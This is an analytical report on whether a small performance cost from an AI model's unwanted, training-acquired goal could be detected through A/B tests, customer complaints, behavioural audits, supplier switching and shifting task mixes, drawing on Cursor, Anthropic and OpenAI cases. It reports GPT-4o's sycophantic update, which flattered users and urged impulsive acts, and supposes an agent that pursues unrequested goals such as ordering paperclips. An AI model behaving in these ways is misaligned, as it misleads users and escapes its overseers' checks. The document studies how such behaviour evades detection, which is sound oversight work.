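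Developers often give a new version to a small share of users. If everyone else stays on the old version, the new version needs only about half as many users as it would in an even split, because the old version's average then has almost no noise. With σ/μ = 2, that is still 8 million users, or about 4 million after adjustment.

Even the largest services can run short of users for A/B tests. Azevedo and colleagues cite a report that Google was dissatisfied with its traffic of 10 billion searches a month. They explain that mature platforms look for improvements of a fraction of a percent, which take enormous samples to detect. Many ideas also compete for the same users. Large companies run tens of thousands of A/B tests a year, as Kohavi and colleagues note, by putting each person in several tests at once. This works as long as the changes don't interact much.

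### Cursor's test of semantic search

Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, has published a live result close in size to a 0.2% overhead. Its agent originally found code with tools such as grep, which searches for exact text. Semantic search looks for code by meaning, so it can find the file that handles authentication even if that word never appears in it. ZenML's *Enhancing AI Coding Agent Performance with Custom Semantic Search* (2025) reports that adding semantic search improved the accuracy of answers on Cursor's internal benchmark by 12.5% on average, with gains from 6.5% to 23.5% depending on the model.

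Cursor published these results in November 2025 together with an A/B test on its users. Only one group's agent had semantic search, but both groups had the same underlying model, as Rogut (2026) points out in *RAG is dead, right??*. The main metric was code retention, which Heule and Katz define in *Continually improving our agent harness* as the fraction of the agent's proposed changes still in the user's codebase after fixed intervals of time.

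Retention was 0.3% higher with semantic search, and 2.6% higher on codebases of 1,000 files or more. Users without it made 2.2% more follow-up requests that showed dissatisfaction.

ZenML notes that Cursor's account omits the test's length, sample sizes and significance levels, so outsiders can't tell whether the 0.3% gain is distinguishable from zero. By the formula, detecting a 0.3% effect takes about 1.8 million × (σ/μ)² users per arm, while a 2.6% effect takes about 24,000 × (σ/μ)². The 0.3% gain is plausible because the gain was larger on big codebases, where searching by meaning should help most, but this is weaker evidence than a confidence interval would be.

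Cursor attributes the small overall figure to the test covering all requests to the agent, many of which don't need a search. If a feature improves a share f of the work by an amount e and leaves the rest unchanged, the average improvement is f × e, and the sample needed to detect it grows by a factor of 1/f². If all of Cursor's gain had come from large codebases, they would have accounted for about 12% of the code. A test restricted to them would need about a seventy-fifth as many observations. Only about 12% of traffic would qualify, so collecting those observations would take about a ninth of the traffic that a test on everybody needs.

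An overhead can be diluted in the same way. Suppose a system's goal reduces its performance by 2% on a tenth of requests and not at all on the others, for an average reduction of 0.2%. A developer who knew which requests were affected could test only those, and would need 40,000 × (σ/μ)² users per arm instead of 4 million × (σ/μ)². Cursor had a good guess about where semantic search would help, but developers may have no similar guess about which requests an unwanted goal affects. They could test many categories of request, but would then need a stricter threshold to avoid false alarms, and so a larger sample.

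Vendors sometimes report that a change had no effect on quality, which is hard to interpret for the same reason. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent works faster with semantic code search* (2026) reports that a similar search tool let the agent finish tasks in 2% less time "without any change in quality". It gives no sample size, so readers cannot rule out a 0.2% loss or gain in quality.

### Comparing whole models

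Cursor could run its experiment because semantic search is a separate tool that engineers can withhold from half the users. They could do the same with a goal written into the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. But a goal acquired in training is spread through the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, so the developer has no otherwise identical model without the goal.

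The developer can still compare one whole model with another. Robinson (2026) describes Cursor testing which of two checkpoints its users prefer. Such a test measures the combined effect of all the differences between the models. If a new model's retention rate is 2.8% higher than the old one's, the test cannot show whether it would have been 3% higher without an overhead of 0.2%.

The result of a live test can also reflect differences outside the models' weights. Heule and Katz say that Cursor spends weeks before launch adapting its scaffold to each new model's strengths and quirks, and engineers may do this slightly better for one model than for another.

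Training a second model without the goal would be closer to a clean test, but the developer would have to know which part of the training produced the goal. The two models would also differ because of randomness in training, and adding more users to the A/B test wouldn't average out that difference.

An overhead can still affect which model wins, but the developer can't attribute the result to the overhead, and so has no particular reason to remove it.

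### Significance or the higher score

What happens after an inconclusive test depends on the developer's rule. Conventionally, a new version replaces the old one only if its lead is statistically significant, which favors the system already running. Suppose a costly system is live, a lean one is 0.2% better, and a million people take part in a test with σ/μ = 2. The lean system has about a 7% chance of a significant lead, so the costly one will usually stay. If the lean system were live instead, the rule would favor it even more strongly, because the costly challenger is worse.

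The developer could instead ship whichever version scores higher. A small advantage then affects the choice in a test of any size, because the lean system scores higher somewhat more than half the time.

Some companies use a rule between these two. Cursor's router chooses a model for each request, and O'Keefe and Volkov, in *How Cursor Router chooses the right model for the task*, explain how it decides when a more expensive model is worth using. They collected hundreds of thousands of turns of live work by different models, and took the user moving on to another task as a sign of success and the user correcting the agent as a sign of failure. For each kind of task, the router can choose an expensive model only if a one-sided test gives about 75% confidence that it does better than the cheap one.

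A lead of about 0.67 standard errors passes this threshold, compared with 1.96 for the conventional test. For 80% power, the true difference has to be about 1.5 standard errors instead of 2.8, so the test needs less than a third as many observations. For example, with 2,500 turns per model on one kind of task and a 90% success rate, the router would reliably detect an improvement of about 1.3 points, compared with 2.4 points under the conventional test. However, a model no better than the cheap one will pass a quarter of the time.

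A 0.2-point difference is far too small for either rule to detect with so few turns. Luck and small real advantages affect more of the outcomes under the looser rule, though, while the conventional rule mostly keeps the current version.

Several researchers argue that the conventional threshold is a poor basis for business decisions. Tripuraneni and Perrault (2021) found it "far from optimal" for Amazon's supply chain and recommended basing it on the results of many past trials. Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests*, recommended deciding by the posterior mean, the best estimate of an effect after combining the test result with the results of earlier tests.

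Suppose the true effects of past ideas were normally distributed around zero with standard deviation τ, and the new test has a standard error of s. The best estimate of the new idea's effect, the posterior mean, is then the measured effect multiplied by τ²/(τ² + s²). If τ is 0.1% and s is 0.4%, a measured lead of 1% shrinks to an estimate of 0.06%. Because the estimate always keeps the sign of the measured effect, the developer should ship the version with the higher score if switching is free, however weak the evidence. If past ideas did harm on average, a new one needs a clear lead to be worth shipping.

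Switching often costs money. Heule and Katz describe a test of a more expensive model for summarising the agent's context. The model made a negligible difference to quality, so Cursor kept the cheaper one. Cursor could see the extra expense directly, but any gain too small to measure did not affect its decision.

### Whether tiny effects are worth looking for

A firm with enough users to detect a 0.2% effect might still do better to run several smaller tests. Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *A/B Testing with Fat Tails*, ask how a firm should divide a limited number of users among many ideas. It can run a few big tests that detect small effects, or many small tests that detect only large ones.

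Whether a firm should run a few big tests or many small ones depends on the distribution of its ideas' true effects. If nearly all effects are modest, a small test hardly ever changes a decision, so a few big tests are better. If the distribution has fat tails, a few ideas are much better than the rest and account for most of the total gain. Even a small test will reveal those ideas, and adding users mostly helps to identify ideas that are worth little. In the paper's model, many small tests are better when the tails are so fat that the third moment, the average of the cubed effects, is infinite.

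The 2018 draft of the paper examined about 1,505 experiments at Bing and found that the distribution of effects had tails so fat that its variance appeared to be infinite. *The inequality of A/B testing* reports that the best 2% of ideas produced 74.8% of the gains. Azevedo and colleagues concluded that Bing's average test was unnecessarily large, and that running more, smaller tests would raise the gains almost in proportion to the number of ideas tested. For example, splitting one test of 20 million users into ten of 2 million would raise the smallest detectable effect from about 0.25% to 0.8%. A firm that took this advice would do better overall but be less able to detect a small overhead.

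The same conclusion needn't hold for every firm. The 2019 overview found fat tails at Facebook and eBay as well, but all of these are consumer internet companies. *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs* (2024) restates the result with its conditions, and the best strategy changes when tails are thinner and users are few. Under the model, a firm can still ship an idea with a small positive estimate, but it shouldn't allocate users to measuring small effects precisely.

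Developers of AI products do chase small gains. Heule and Katz say that improving Cursor's agent is mostly a matter of "obsessively stacking small optimizations". But an engineer has thought of each of these changes and can switch it on or off. Removing an overhead caused by a model's goals would be hard, and the payoff would be known to be small, with no chance of a rare huge success. A firm that allocated its tests as Azevedo and colleagues suggest would have little reason to start.

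### A favourable test of a bad update

All these calculations assume that the metric captures what the developer cares about. OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, shows what can happen when it doesn't. The update, which OpenAI finished rolling out on April 25, 2025, made the model noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

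OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update came to be released. OpenAI had run benchmarks, safety checks and an A/B test with a small number of users. The A/B test tracked thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. The benchmark results were generally good, and the users in the test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of OpenAI's deployment checks measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched the model because of the positive results, and later called this "the wrong call".

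A bigger test would not have helped, because people often like agreeable answers and a larger sample would only have measured their preference for this model more precisely. The update had also added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the signals OpenAI trained the model on, so the A/B test partly measured whether training the model to earn good ratings had worked.

The changes also seem to have interacted. OpenAI combined adjustments, including changes to how the model used feedback, memory and fresher data, after testing many of them separately. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have tipped the model into sycophancy. Azevedo and colleagues assume that the gains from different changes add up, which they acknowledge is a simplification and which seems not to have held here.

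An A/B test can miss even a large performance loss if its metrics don't cover it, while a big enough test would detect a 0.2% drop in ratings. Selecting systems through such tests favours those that score well on the metric, which may not be the efficient ones. An overhead of 0.2% would easily survive this selection if the goal that caused it also made the model slightly more pleasant to talk to.

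OpenAI spent the two days after release monitoring early use and feedback, and by Sunday, April 27, it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

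## Customers' results, complaints and purchases

As OpenAI found with GPT-4o, people who use a system every day can catch problems that its developer's tests miss. They see far more of its work than any test covers, so they might also catch a small overhead. But a supplier loses business over a 0.2% overhead only if it affects a customer's results and the customer notices the loss, blames the AI system for it, and complains or leaves.

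### From failed tasks to lost sales

An online shop might compare two AI systems for answering shoppers' questions, a lean one that handles 70.0% of chats successfully and a costly one that handles 69.8%. If the shop grades its chats, it needs 840,000 per system to detect this difference, the same number of observations as a benchmark needs. At 10,000 chats a month with each system, collecting them would take seven years.

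Many companies would judge the assistant by sales instead, and sales are much noisier. The best evidence comes from advertisers, who also pay for a service whose benefit shows up only in what their customers buy. *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2015) analyses 25 large field experiments in which US retailers and brokerages spent a total of $2.8 million on online ads. Most of the experiments reached millions of people, but the median confidence interval for the return on investment was still more than 100 percentage points wide. An informative experiment can easily need more than 10 million person-weeks of data, because the standard deviation of one person's purchases is commonly ten times the mean.

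An earlier version of the paper, *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2013), works through a typical campaign that costs 14 cents per person. People spend $7 on average over two weeks, with a standard deviation of $75. If half of each extra dollar of sales is profit, the ads must raise sales by 35 cents per person, or 5%, to earn a 25% return. Using a one-sided 5% threshold, an experiment on 2 million people would detect that rise about 95% of the time, while one on 200,000 people would detect it 26% of the time. Of the 25 real experiments, only three were large enough to reliably distinguish a 50% return from breaking even.

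When the standard deviation is ten times the mean, the sample-size formula gives 400 million shoppers per arm to detect a 0.2% change in sales, rather than the 5% in this example. That is more than the population of the United States. Lewis and Rao found that adjusting for past purchases reduced the variance by up to 40%, but even a 40% reduction would leave 240 million shoppers per arm.

The effect on the shop's sales is even harder to detect, because only some of those sales depend on the assistant. Suppose that a fifth do, and that those sales fall in proportion to successful chats. The drop in successful chats from 70.0% to 69.8% would then lower total sales by about 0.06%, which would take nearly 5 billion shoppers per arm to detect.

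An overhead is in one respect easier to measure than the effect of an ad, because it lasts as long as the system does and every extra week of data helps. An ad's effect fades, and Lewis and Rao show that adding another week of data makes the estimate less precise once that week's effect falls below half the average so far. A shop with 4 million shoppers per arm could in principle collect the equivalent of 400 million per arm in about four years, if people's purchases in each fortnight were independent of those in the last. But people's buying habits tend to persist, and few companies would keep two AI systems unchanged for four years.

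Most customers change supplier and compare this quarter's results with last quarter's, without running an experiment. Lewis and Rao calculate how misleading this kind of comparison can be for an advertiser. If an ad costs half a cent to show and each extra sale earns $30, the ad pays for itself if it persuades one person in 6,000. If the people who see it were already 10% more likely to buy than everyone else, that difference can be 600 times larger than the effect of the ad. A shop that changes its assistant just before a holiday season has a similar problem, because the season also affects its sales.

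Even a very large company may be unable to measure an effect of this size. Lewis and Rao describe an experiment, which they put in the tens of millions of dollars, in which eBay varied its search advertising by region. For searches that didn't include eBay's name, the estimated effect on sales was 0.44%, with a standard error of 0.62%. eBay couldn't distinguish this estimate from zero, although it was more than twice the overhead in question.

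Lewis and Rao conclude that there is little "selective pressure" on how much firms advertise. If so, similar firms should be able to spend very different amounts for years. Among online brokerages with similar businesses and identical gross margins, ETrade spent 12.63% of its revenue on advertising, Scottrade 8.45% and TD Ameritrade about 1.8%. These gaps fit their account and are many times larger than 0.2%, but Lewis and Rao don't regard them as conclusive, since firms can have good reasons to choose different strategies. Each firm knew exactly what it spent on ads but couldn't measure how much the ads brought in.

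### What users believe about their own work

If customers could feel that a system had become slightly worse, they wouldn't need an experiment to detect it. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) compared developers' impressions with measured times. The study included 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. They listed 246 real tasks, and a random draw decided for each task whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

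The tasks took the developers 19% longer with AI. Before starting, they had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Economists had forecast a 39% reduction, and machine learning experts 38%.

The developers' estimate was wrong by 39 points, nearly 200 times the overhead in question. Their own time records for each task contradicted their overall impression. Working with AI may feel easier even when it takes longer, which would bias a comparison between working with and without it. Two nearly identical AI systems should feel about the same to use, so this bias would matter less when a customer compares them. But a user who can't tell faster from slower when the difference is this large is unlikely to notice a difference of a fifth of a percent.

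The trial was too noisy to detect a 0.2% change in time. Its 95% confidence interval ranged from a 2% to a 39% increase. With the same noise per task, detecting a 0.2% change would require about 4 million tasks. At the trial's average of two hours per task, that is more than 4,000 years of full-time work for one person.

METR (2026), the research organisation that ran the first trial, has since published results from a second, which began in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and over 800 tasks. The ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

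METR considers these figures unreliable, and probably too low. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably put off others. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks to avoid the risk of doing them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but twenty without it. METR now thinks AI probably speeds developers up more than it did in early 2025, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for how much.

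The slowdown in the first trial is therefore not a reliable indication of how current tools affect developers' speed, but its finding about perception still holds. METR still warns that developers' estimates of their own speedup can be quite unreliable. The second trial also had a new problem with measuring time, because developers now often work on something else while an agent runs, and some couldn't say how long a task had taken them. A trial comparing two AI systems would keep more of its participants, because nobody would have to give up AI, but it would have the same problem.

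### Six weeks of complaints about Claude Code

Users can still notice when something goes wrong. In March and April 2026, many people complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the models, whose weights hadn't changed.

Anthropic made the first change on March 4. Claude Code has a setting for reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks before it acts. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen, so Anthropic lowered the default to medium. In its tests, medium effort had led to slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most users stayed on medium. It restored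 the high default on April 7.

The second change, on March 26, contained a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so that the model has a record of why it made each edit. Anthropic caches recently processed text, which makes the next message cheaper, but drops it after a period of inactivity. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, the system had to process the whole conversation again. To reduce that cost, Anthropic meant to delete old reasoning once, when the user returned, but the software deleted it on every turn for the rest of the session. The model gradually lost the record of its reasons, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools. The deletions also made the cache useless, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.

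The third change came on April 16, together with the new Opus 4.7 model. Opus 4.7 tended to write at length, so Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words, unless a task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal tests had shown no loss of quality. Anthropic later removed lines of the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations on each version. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the length limits on April 20.

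Anthropic had begun investigating in early March, but at first it could hardly distinguish the reports from normal variation in user feedback. Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague, inconsistent decline. Neither the staff's own use of Claude Code nor the company's evaluations reproduced the problems. Two unrelated internal experiments made the memory bug harder to find, and one of them suppressed it in most sessions. The change that caused it had already passed human and automated code review and several kinds of test. Finding the cause took more than a week.

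The bug appeared only in sessions that a user had left idle. Some users normally work in such sessions, though Anthropic calls them a corner case. The software developer Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, counted 11 of them open at once and estimated that he spent more time in them than in new ones. An internal test that started every session afresh would not have covered most of his work.

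Anthropic's internal tests did show a small loss from the change in reasoning effort, but the company judged the shorter waits to be worth it. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* is therefore a little unfair when it concludes that the tests failed to catch any of the three problems. The clearest failure is the prompt line, the only one of the three whose size Anthropic gives. It caused a 3% drop, which is 15 times the 0.2% overhead. If that meant a fall in the success rate from 70% to 67%, a test would need about 3,700 tasks per version to detect it reliably, compared with 840,000 for a fall of 0.2 points.

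Anthropic has since promised broader evaluations for every change to the system prompt, slower releases, and more staff using the same version of Claude Code as customers. These steps should catch more drops of 3%. Anthropic also gave the faulty code to its automated reviewer. Opus 4.7 found the memory bug when it could see enough of the surrounding code, but Opus 4.6 didn't. Better models may therefore find such bugs before release without any measurement of quality, but reviewing code wouldn't reveal an overhead in the weights.

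Anthropic could isolate the prompt line because it was a separate piece of text. Running the model with and without it on a suitable evaluation revealed the loss, and the obvious remedy was to delete the line. A goal acquired in training is not a separate piece of text that can be deleted.

The complaints don't prove that users can notice a 3% drop. They began in early March, and when Anthropic added the prompt line six weeks later, they were already loud and Anthropic was investigating. The line stayed in place for only four days. Users were mainly reacting to the lower reasoning effort and the memory bug, and Anthropic doesn't say how much either reduced performance.

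### Which losses people report

Anthropic had a similar problem the year before. According to Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), three bugs in the infrastructure that runs Claude intermittently degraded its answers between August and early September 2025. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that some requests went to the wrong servers, some answers contained odd characters or broken code, and the system chose lower-quality responses more often than it should have.

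The faults lasted for weeks. According to Anthropic's notices, quoted by Willison (2025) in *Anthropic status*, one bug affected "a small percentage" of Claude Sonnet 4 requests from August 5 to September 4, and more of them from August 29. A second bug affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and the smaller Haiku 3.5 from August 26 to September 5. Briefly's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs Behind Claude Performance Issues* reports that the routing error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in its worst hour, on August 31. As in 2026, reports of problems at first looked like normal variation.

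These faults were in servers and routing, whereas the 2026 ones were in Claude Code itself. Both sets of faults harmed only some requests, which affects how easily people notice them. Suppose a fault hits 1% of requests and lowers the success rate on those by 20 points. The average loss is 0.2 points, the same as the overhead. But anyone who gets an answer full of stray characters knows at once that something is broken and can send a screenshot.

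When an overhead slightly lowers the chance of success on every task, users cannot attribute any particular failure to it. Raising the failure rate from 30.0% to 30.2% means about 0.7% more failures. If complaints rise in proportion, a supplier that gets 10,000 a week will get about 67 more. Chance alone would move the weekly total by about 100 in either direction. To detect the increase, the supplier would have to compare about 35 weeks before the change with 35 weeks after it. During that time it would probably gain users and release new models, either of which could change the number of complaints by far more than 0.7%.

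The result is different if the same average loss comes from rare, recognisable failures. Suppose a service handles 10 million tasks a day, and an unwanted goal ruins one in 500 by making the agent order unrequested paperclips, for a total of 20,000 ruined tasks a day. If only one affected customer in a thousand complained, the supplier would receive 20 reports a day of the same strange behaviour, and the pattern would be clear without a significance test. Complaints can therefore expose an overhead too small for a benchmark to detect, provided it takes a form that people recognise. Ordinary-looking mistakes would blend in with the 30% of tasks that fail anyway.

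InfoQ quotes a user who says that quality drops are obvious in interactive use but go unnoticed in automated pipelines until several tasks later. Customers who hand whole workflows to agents see less of the intermediate work, so they have fewer chances to notice small problems.

### Auditing behaviour from outside

A determined customer can look for changes in how a system works as well as in whether it succeeds. InfoQ reports that Stella Laurenzo published an independent audit of Claude Code covering 6,852 session files, with 17,871 blocks of reasoning and 234,760 tool calls. Laurenzo found that Claude had become more likely to edit a codebase before researching it, and that its reasoning had become measurably shallower. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm every claim in the audit, but the symptoms closely match the three causes Anthropic identified.

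An auditor gets much more data by measuring behaviour than by measuring success, and doesn't have to decide whether any of the work was good. A coding session may end in one success or failure, but Laurenzo's sessions contained an average of 34 tool calls each. Suppose half the sessions came before a change and half after it, and the auditor measures the share of tool calls that read a file, which starts at about half. If every call were independent, the audit could reliably detect a shift of about 0.6 percentage points. But calls within a session resemble each other, and if each session counted as a single observation, the smallest reliably detectable shift would be about 3.4 points.

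The audit compared different periods, however, and didn't assign sessions at random. A team that had moved from writing new features to fixing small bugs would also see fewer files read before editing, even if the model hadn't changed. The audit is more convincing because it matches Anthropic's dated list of changes.

The same advantage applies when a customer suspects a supplier of silently replacing one model with another. Suppose the original model opens 50% of its answers with a heading and the replacement opens 60% that way. About 400 answers from each would be enough to detect the change, and the customer could collect them in an afternoon by sending the same questions again. If the replacement were also 0.2 points worse at the work, confirming that would take hundreds of thousands of graded tasks, so audits of silent swaps find changed behaviour more easily than changed quality. InfoQ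 reported that Reddit users found Claude Code was passing tasks to the cheaper Haiku model more often than they expected, which they could see only in detailed logs. The logs recorded which model had done the work, but not whether the work was worse.

Customers might therefore reject a system because they dislike how its goal makes it behave, without ever learning that the goal also costs 0.2%.

### From dissatisfaction to a new supplier

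Customers who detect a loss still have to act on it. Data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to models from many suppliers, suggests most applications rarely split their work between models. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) found that only 35.8% of these applications used two or more models in the latest month, and that the median application sent all its work to one model. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) found that more firms were using several models than before, but most still concentrated on one. They interpret this as a sign that firms experiment with other models more than they rely on them.

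Some evidence points the other way. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) found that applications on OpenRouter often used several models, and that new models gained users within weeks. Aubakirova and colleagues (2026) write in *State of AI*, a study of OpenRouter's traffic, that in programming "even modest changes in model quality or latency can shift share week to week". But they don't say how large a modest change is, and model releases bring changes much larger than 0.2%.

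Retention data from Aubakirova and colleagues help to explain this. Most groups of new users leave a model quickly, but about 40% of those who started with Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025 were still using it in the fifth month. The researchers suggest that these users stayed because the model was the first to solve a problem they had, and they then built their software around it. If so, they would have little reason to switch to a rival that was 0.2% better.

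Buyers' responses to small differences are clearer for price, because buyers can read it off a page. Economists measure these responses by elasticity, the percentage change in use that goes with a 1% change in price. Aubakirova and colleagues found that a 10% lower price goes with only 0.5–0.7% more use, an elasticity of 0.05 to 0.07. At that rate, a 0.2% higher price would go with about 0.01% less use. Demirer and colleagues estimated a short-run elasticity just above one, so a supplier would lose slightly more than 0.2% of its use after the same price rise.

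Aubakirova and colleagues compared models of different quality. Better models tend to cost more and buyers still want them, which hides some of the effect of price, so their estimate shouldn't be read as cause and effect. Demirer and colleagues used data on companies that host the same open-weight model, so the products are nearly identical and buyers have less reason to pay extra. Their estimate is the better guide to competition between the lean and costly systems, which are alike except for the overhead.

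Neither estimate shows what happens when prices differ by only 0.2%. With an elasticity near one, most buyers may ignore such a small difference while a few who were already undecided choose differently, rather than every buyer cutting its use by 0.2%. Software also makes some of these choices. OpenRouter can choose a host for each request based on price, speed and waiting time, and a program that picks the cheapest host will respond to any price difference, however small. Software can't respond to a loss of quality that nobody has measured, so buyers should respond less to a hidden 0.2% loss of quality than to a 0.2% price rise.

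Buyers also tolerate price gaps much larger than this. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites a study of OpenRouter's traffic between May and September 2025, in which closed models processed about 80% of all tokens. They cost $1.86 per million tokens on average, compared with $0.23 for open models, which reached about 90% of their performance. Some of those buyers were surely paying for the better performance, but the paper attributes part of the gap to the work of switching. A company that changes models may have to set up its software connections, credentials and access rules again, rewrite its prompts, and rebuild the tests it had tuned to the old model. The paper adds that buyers will switch if the difference in price and performance is large enough.

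For most customers, a 0.2% difference isn't worth acting on. A company that spends $100,000 a year on AI would save $200 by avoiding a 0.2% increase in its bill. Even if the AI's work were worth ten times what the company spent, losing 0.2% of that value would cost $2,000 a year. A week of an engineer's time spent rewriting prompts and rerunning tests could easily cost more.

Customers may fail to act even on a large and well-publicised finding. eBay also tested ads on searches that contained its own name, and found that most people who clicked on them would have reached the site anyway through the ordinary results. Rao and Simonov (2018), in *Firms’ Reactions to Public Information on Business Practices*, used five years of bidding data to see how other advertisers responded to the press coverage. Among firms in eBay's position, with no competitors advertising on their names, only 11% stopped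 buying such ads. Firms also didn't start running more experiments of their own, although the coverage had shown how easy and valuable these could be.

Very large customers are the most likely to act on a 0.2% difference. A company that handles 10 million support chats a month, and can tell automatically whether each one solved the problem, could give 840,000 chats to each of two systems in about five days. If the lean system solved 0.2 percentage points more of them, 20,000 fewer chats a month would go to human staff. At $5 each, that would save $100,000 a month, enough to pay for a switch many times over. But the company would be comparing two complete products from two suppliers, which may differ by several points for other reasons. The overhead would decide the contract only if the other differences came to less than 0.2 points in total.

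## Changing mixes of tasks

A system's average success rate depends on its task mix, which is the share of each kind of task among the requests it receives. Those shares can easily change by more percentage points than a small overhead takes off the success rate. A company that compares two systems on its support chats therefore has to give both the same mix. If one system receives slightly more of the difficult chats, it will score worse for that reason alone, and grading more chats won't correct this.

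### How the mix moves an average

An average success rate is the sum, over all types of task, of each type's share of the work (w) multiplied by the success rate on that type (p):

average = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

Suppose the lean system succeeds on 90% of easy tasks and 50% of hard ones, and half its work is of each type. Its average is 70%. If hard tasks rise to 51% of the work, the average falls to 69.6%. The system is as good as before, but its score has dropped by 0.4 points, twice the direct loss of 0.2 points in the running example. If hard tasks rose to only 50.5%, the score would drop by the same amount as that direct loss.

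A shift in the mix can also hide the loss or make it look like a gain. Suppose the costly system scores 0.2 points lower than the lean one on both types of task, with 89.8% on easy tasks and 49.8% on hard ones. If 49% of its tasks are hard, it averages 70.2% and appears to beat the lean system, which scores 70.0% on an even mix.

Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) gives the example of a university where Department A admits a smaller fraction of its applicants overall than Department B, but a larger fraction of both its science and its humanities applicants. This can happen if a larger share of A's applicants than of B's come from the group that both departments admit less often.

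Anthropic (2026), in the January edition of its Economic Index reports on how people use Claude, compared success rates with the level of education needed to understand users' prompts. Success was lower in countries with more sophisticated prompts but higher in US states with more sophisticated prompts, although the relationship across states was no longer significant after controlling for other features of the conversations. Anthropic suggests that more educated populations may attempt harder tasks.

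### Which comparisons cancel the shift

The change in an average between two periods splits exactly into two parts. With w and p for the old shares and success rates, and w′ and p′ for the new ones,

change = Σ w′(p′ − p) + Σ (w′ − w)p.

The first sum is the change in performance on each type of task, and it is the only one that gives information about the system. The second is the change in the mix of tasks.

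If a selector randomly splits traffic between two systems at the same time, their task mixes differ only by chance, and the second sum is close to zero. With 840,000 tasks per system, as in the example above, these chance differences would typically move the comparison by about 0.03 points, which the usual standard error already includes. Scoring both systems on the same benchmark eliminates the difference in mix.

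Random assignment doesn't fully protect a long live test, because people may change what they ask for once they know what a system can do. Anthropic's January report warns that users may respond to a better model by bringing it harder versions of similar tasks. If the lean system were better and its users did this, the harder tasks could lower its success rate.

Developers can run both kinds of controlled comparison, on benchmarks and on live users. But when they track their own success rates or complaints from month to month, they are comparing different mixes of tasks. A buyer who compares results before and after switching systems has the same problem. Very large customers can split their work between systems at random, but most firms rely mainly on one model, so they seldom have two systems doing the same work at the same time.

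In a market that rewards profit, suppliers are compared at the same time, but they serve different customers. Demirer and colleagues found that no single model leads across all uses, and that applications differ widely in how much intelligence they need. A more efficient supplier whose customers bring harder work could therefore have more failures and higher costs per task than a less efficient rival whose customers bring easier work. The supplier's advantage is real, but its market results combine that advantage with the difference in work.

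### How fast real mixes change

Between November 2025 and February 2026, personal use rose from 35% to 42% of conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, and coursework fell from 19% to 12%. The March edition of the Index (Anthropic, 2026) attributes part of the fall in coursework to winter breaks, and notes that new sign-ups around February brought in more casual users. Coding was also moving from the chat service to the API, which developers use to build Claude into their own software. The ten most common tasks fell from 24% of conversations to 19%.

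The effect of such a shift on average success depends on the gap in success rates between the types of task involved. In the January report, Claude judged whether conversations had succeeded, a measure that Anthropic considers right in direction but not exact. By this measure, Claude succeeded on 78% of requests about everyday personal matters and 61% of software development requests. If seven points of traffic moved from tasks with the lower rate to tasks with the higher one, average success would rise by about 1.2 points, six times the overhead, with no change in the model. Success was 67% on Claude.ai and 49% on the API, so a supplier that pooled the two would see its average drop by 0.2 points if the API's share rose by just over one point.

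The mix of tasks also changes within a week. Anthropic (2026), in the June edition, found that personal use rose from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. With the same 17-point gap, that would change average success by more than 2 points every weekend. On April 14, the day before the US filing deadline, tax-related requests in the US were eight times as common as on an average day in May. A customer who changed systems on a Friday, or in the middle of April, could easily mistake either pattern for a difference in quality. Comparing whole weeks removes the weekend effect but not the seasonal changes or the trend.

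The largest shift comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace for models. *State of AI* reports that programming rose from roughly 11% of all tokens in early 2025 to more than 50% by late November, an average of nearly a point a week. At that rate, the half-point shift that looks like the overhead in the worked example would take less than a week. The shift is smaller when measured in requests. Programming prompts are three to four times as long as general ones, so half of all tokens is probably only a fifth to a quarter of requests. A buyer who cares about tasks and a supplier who pays for tokens would therefore calculate different mixes from the same records.

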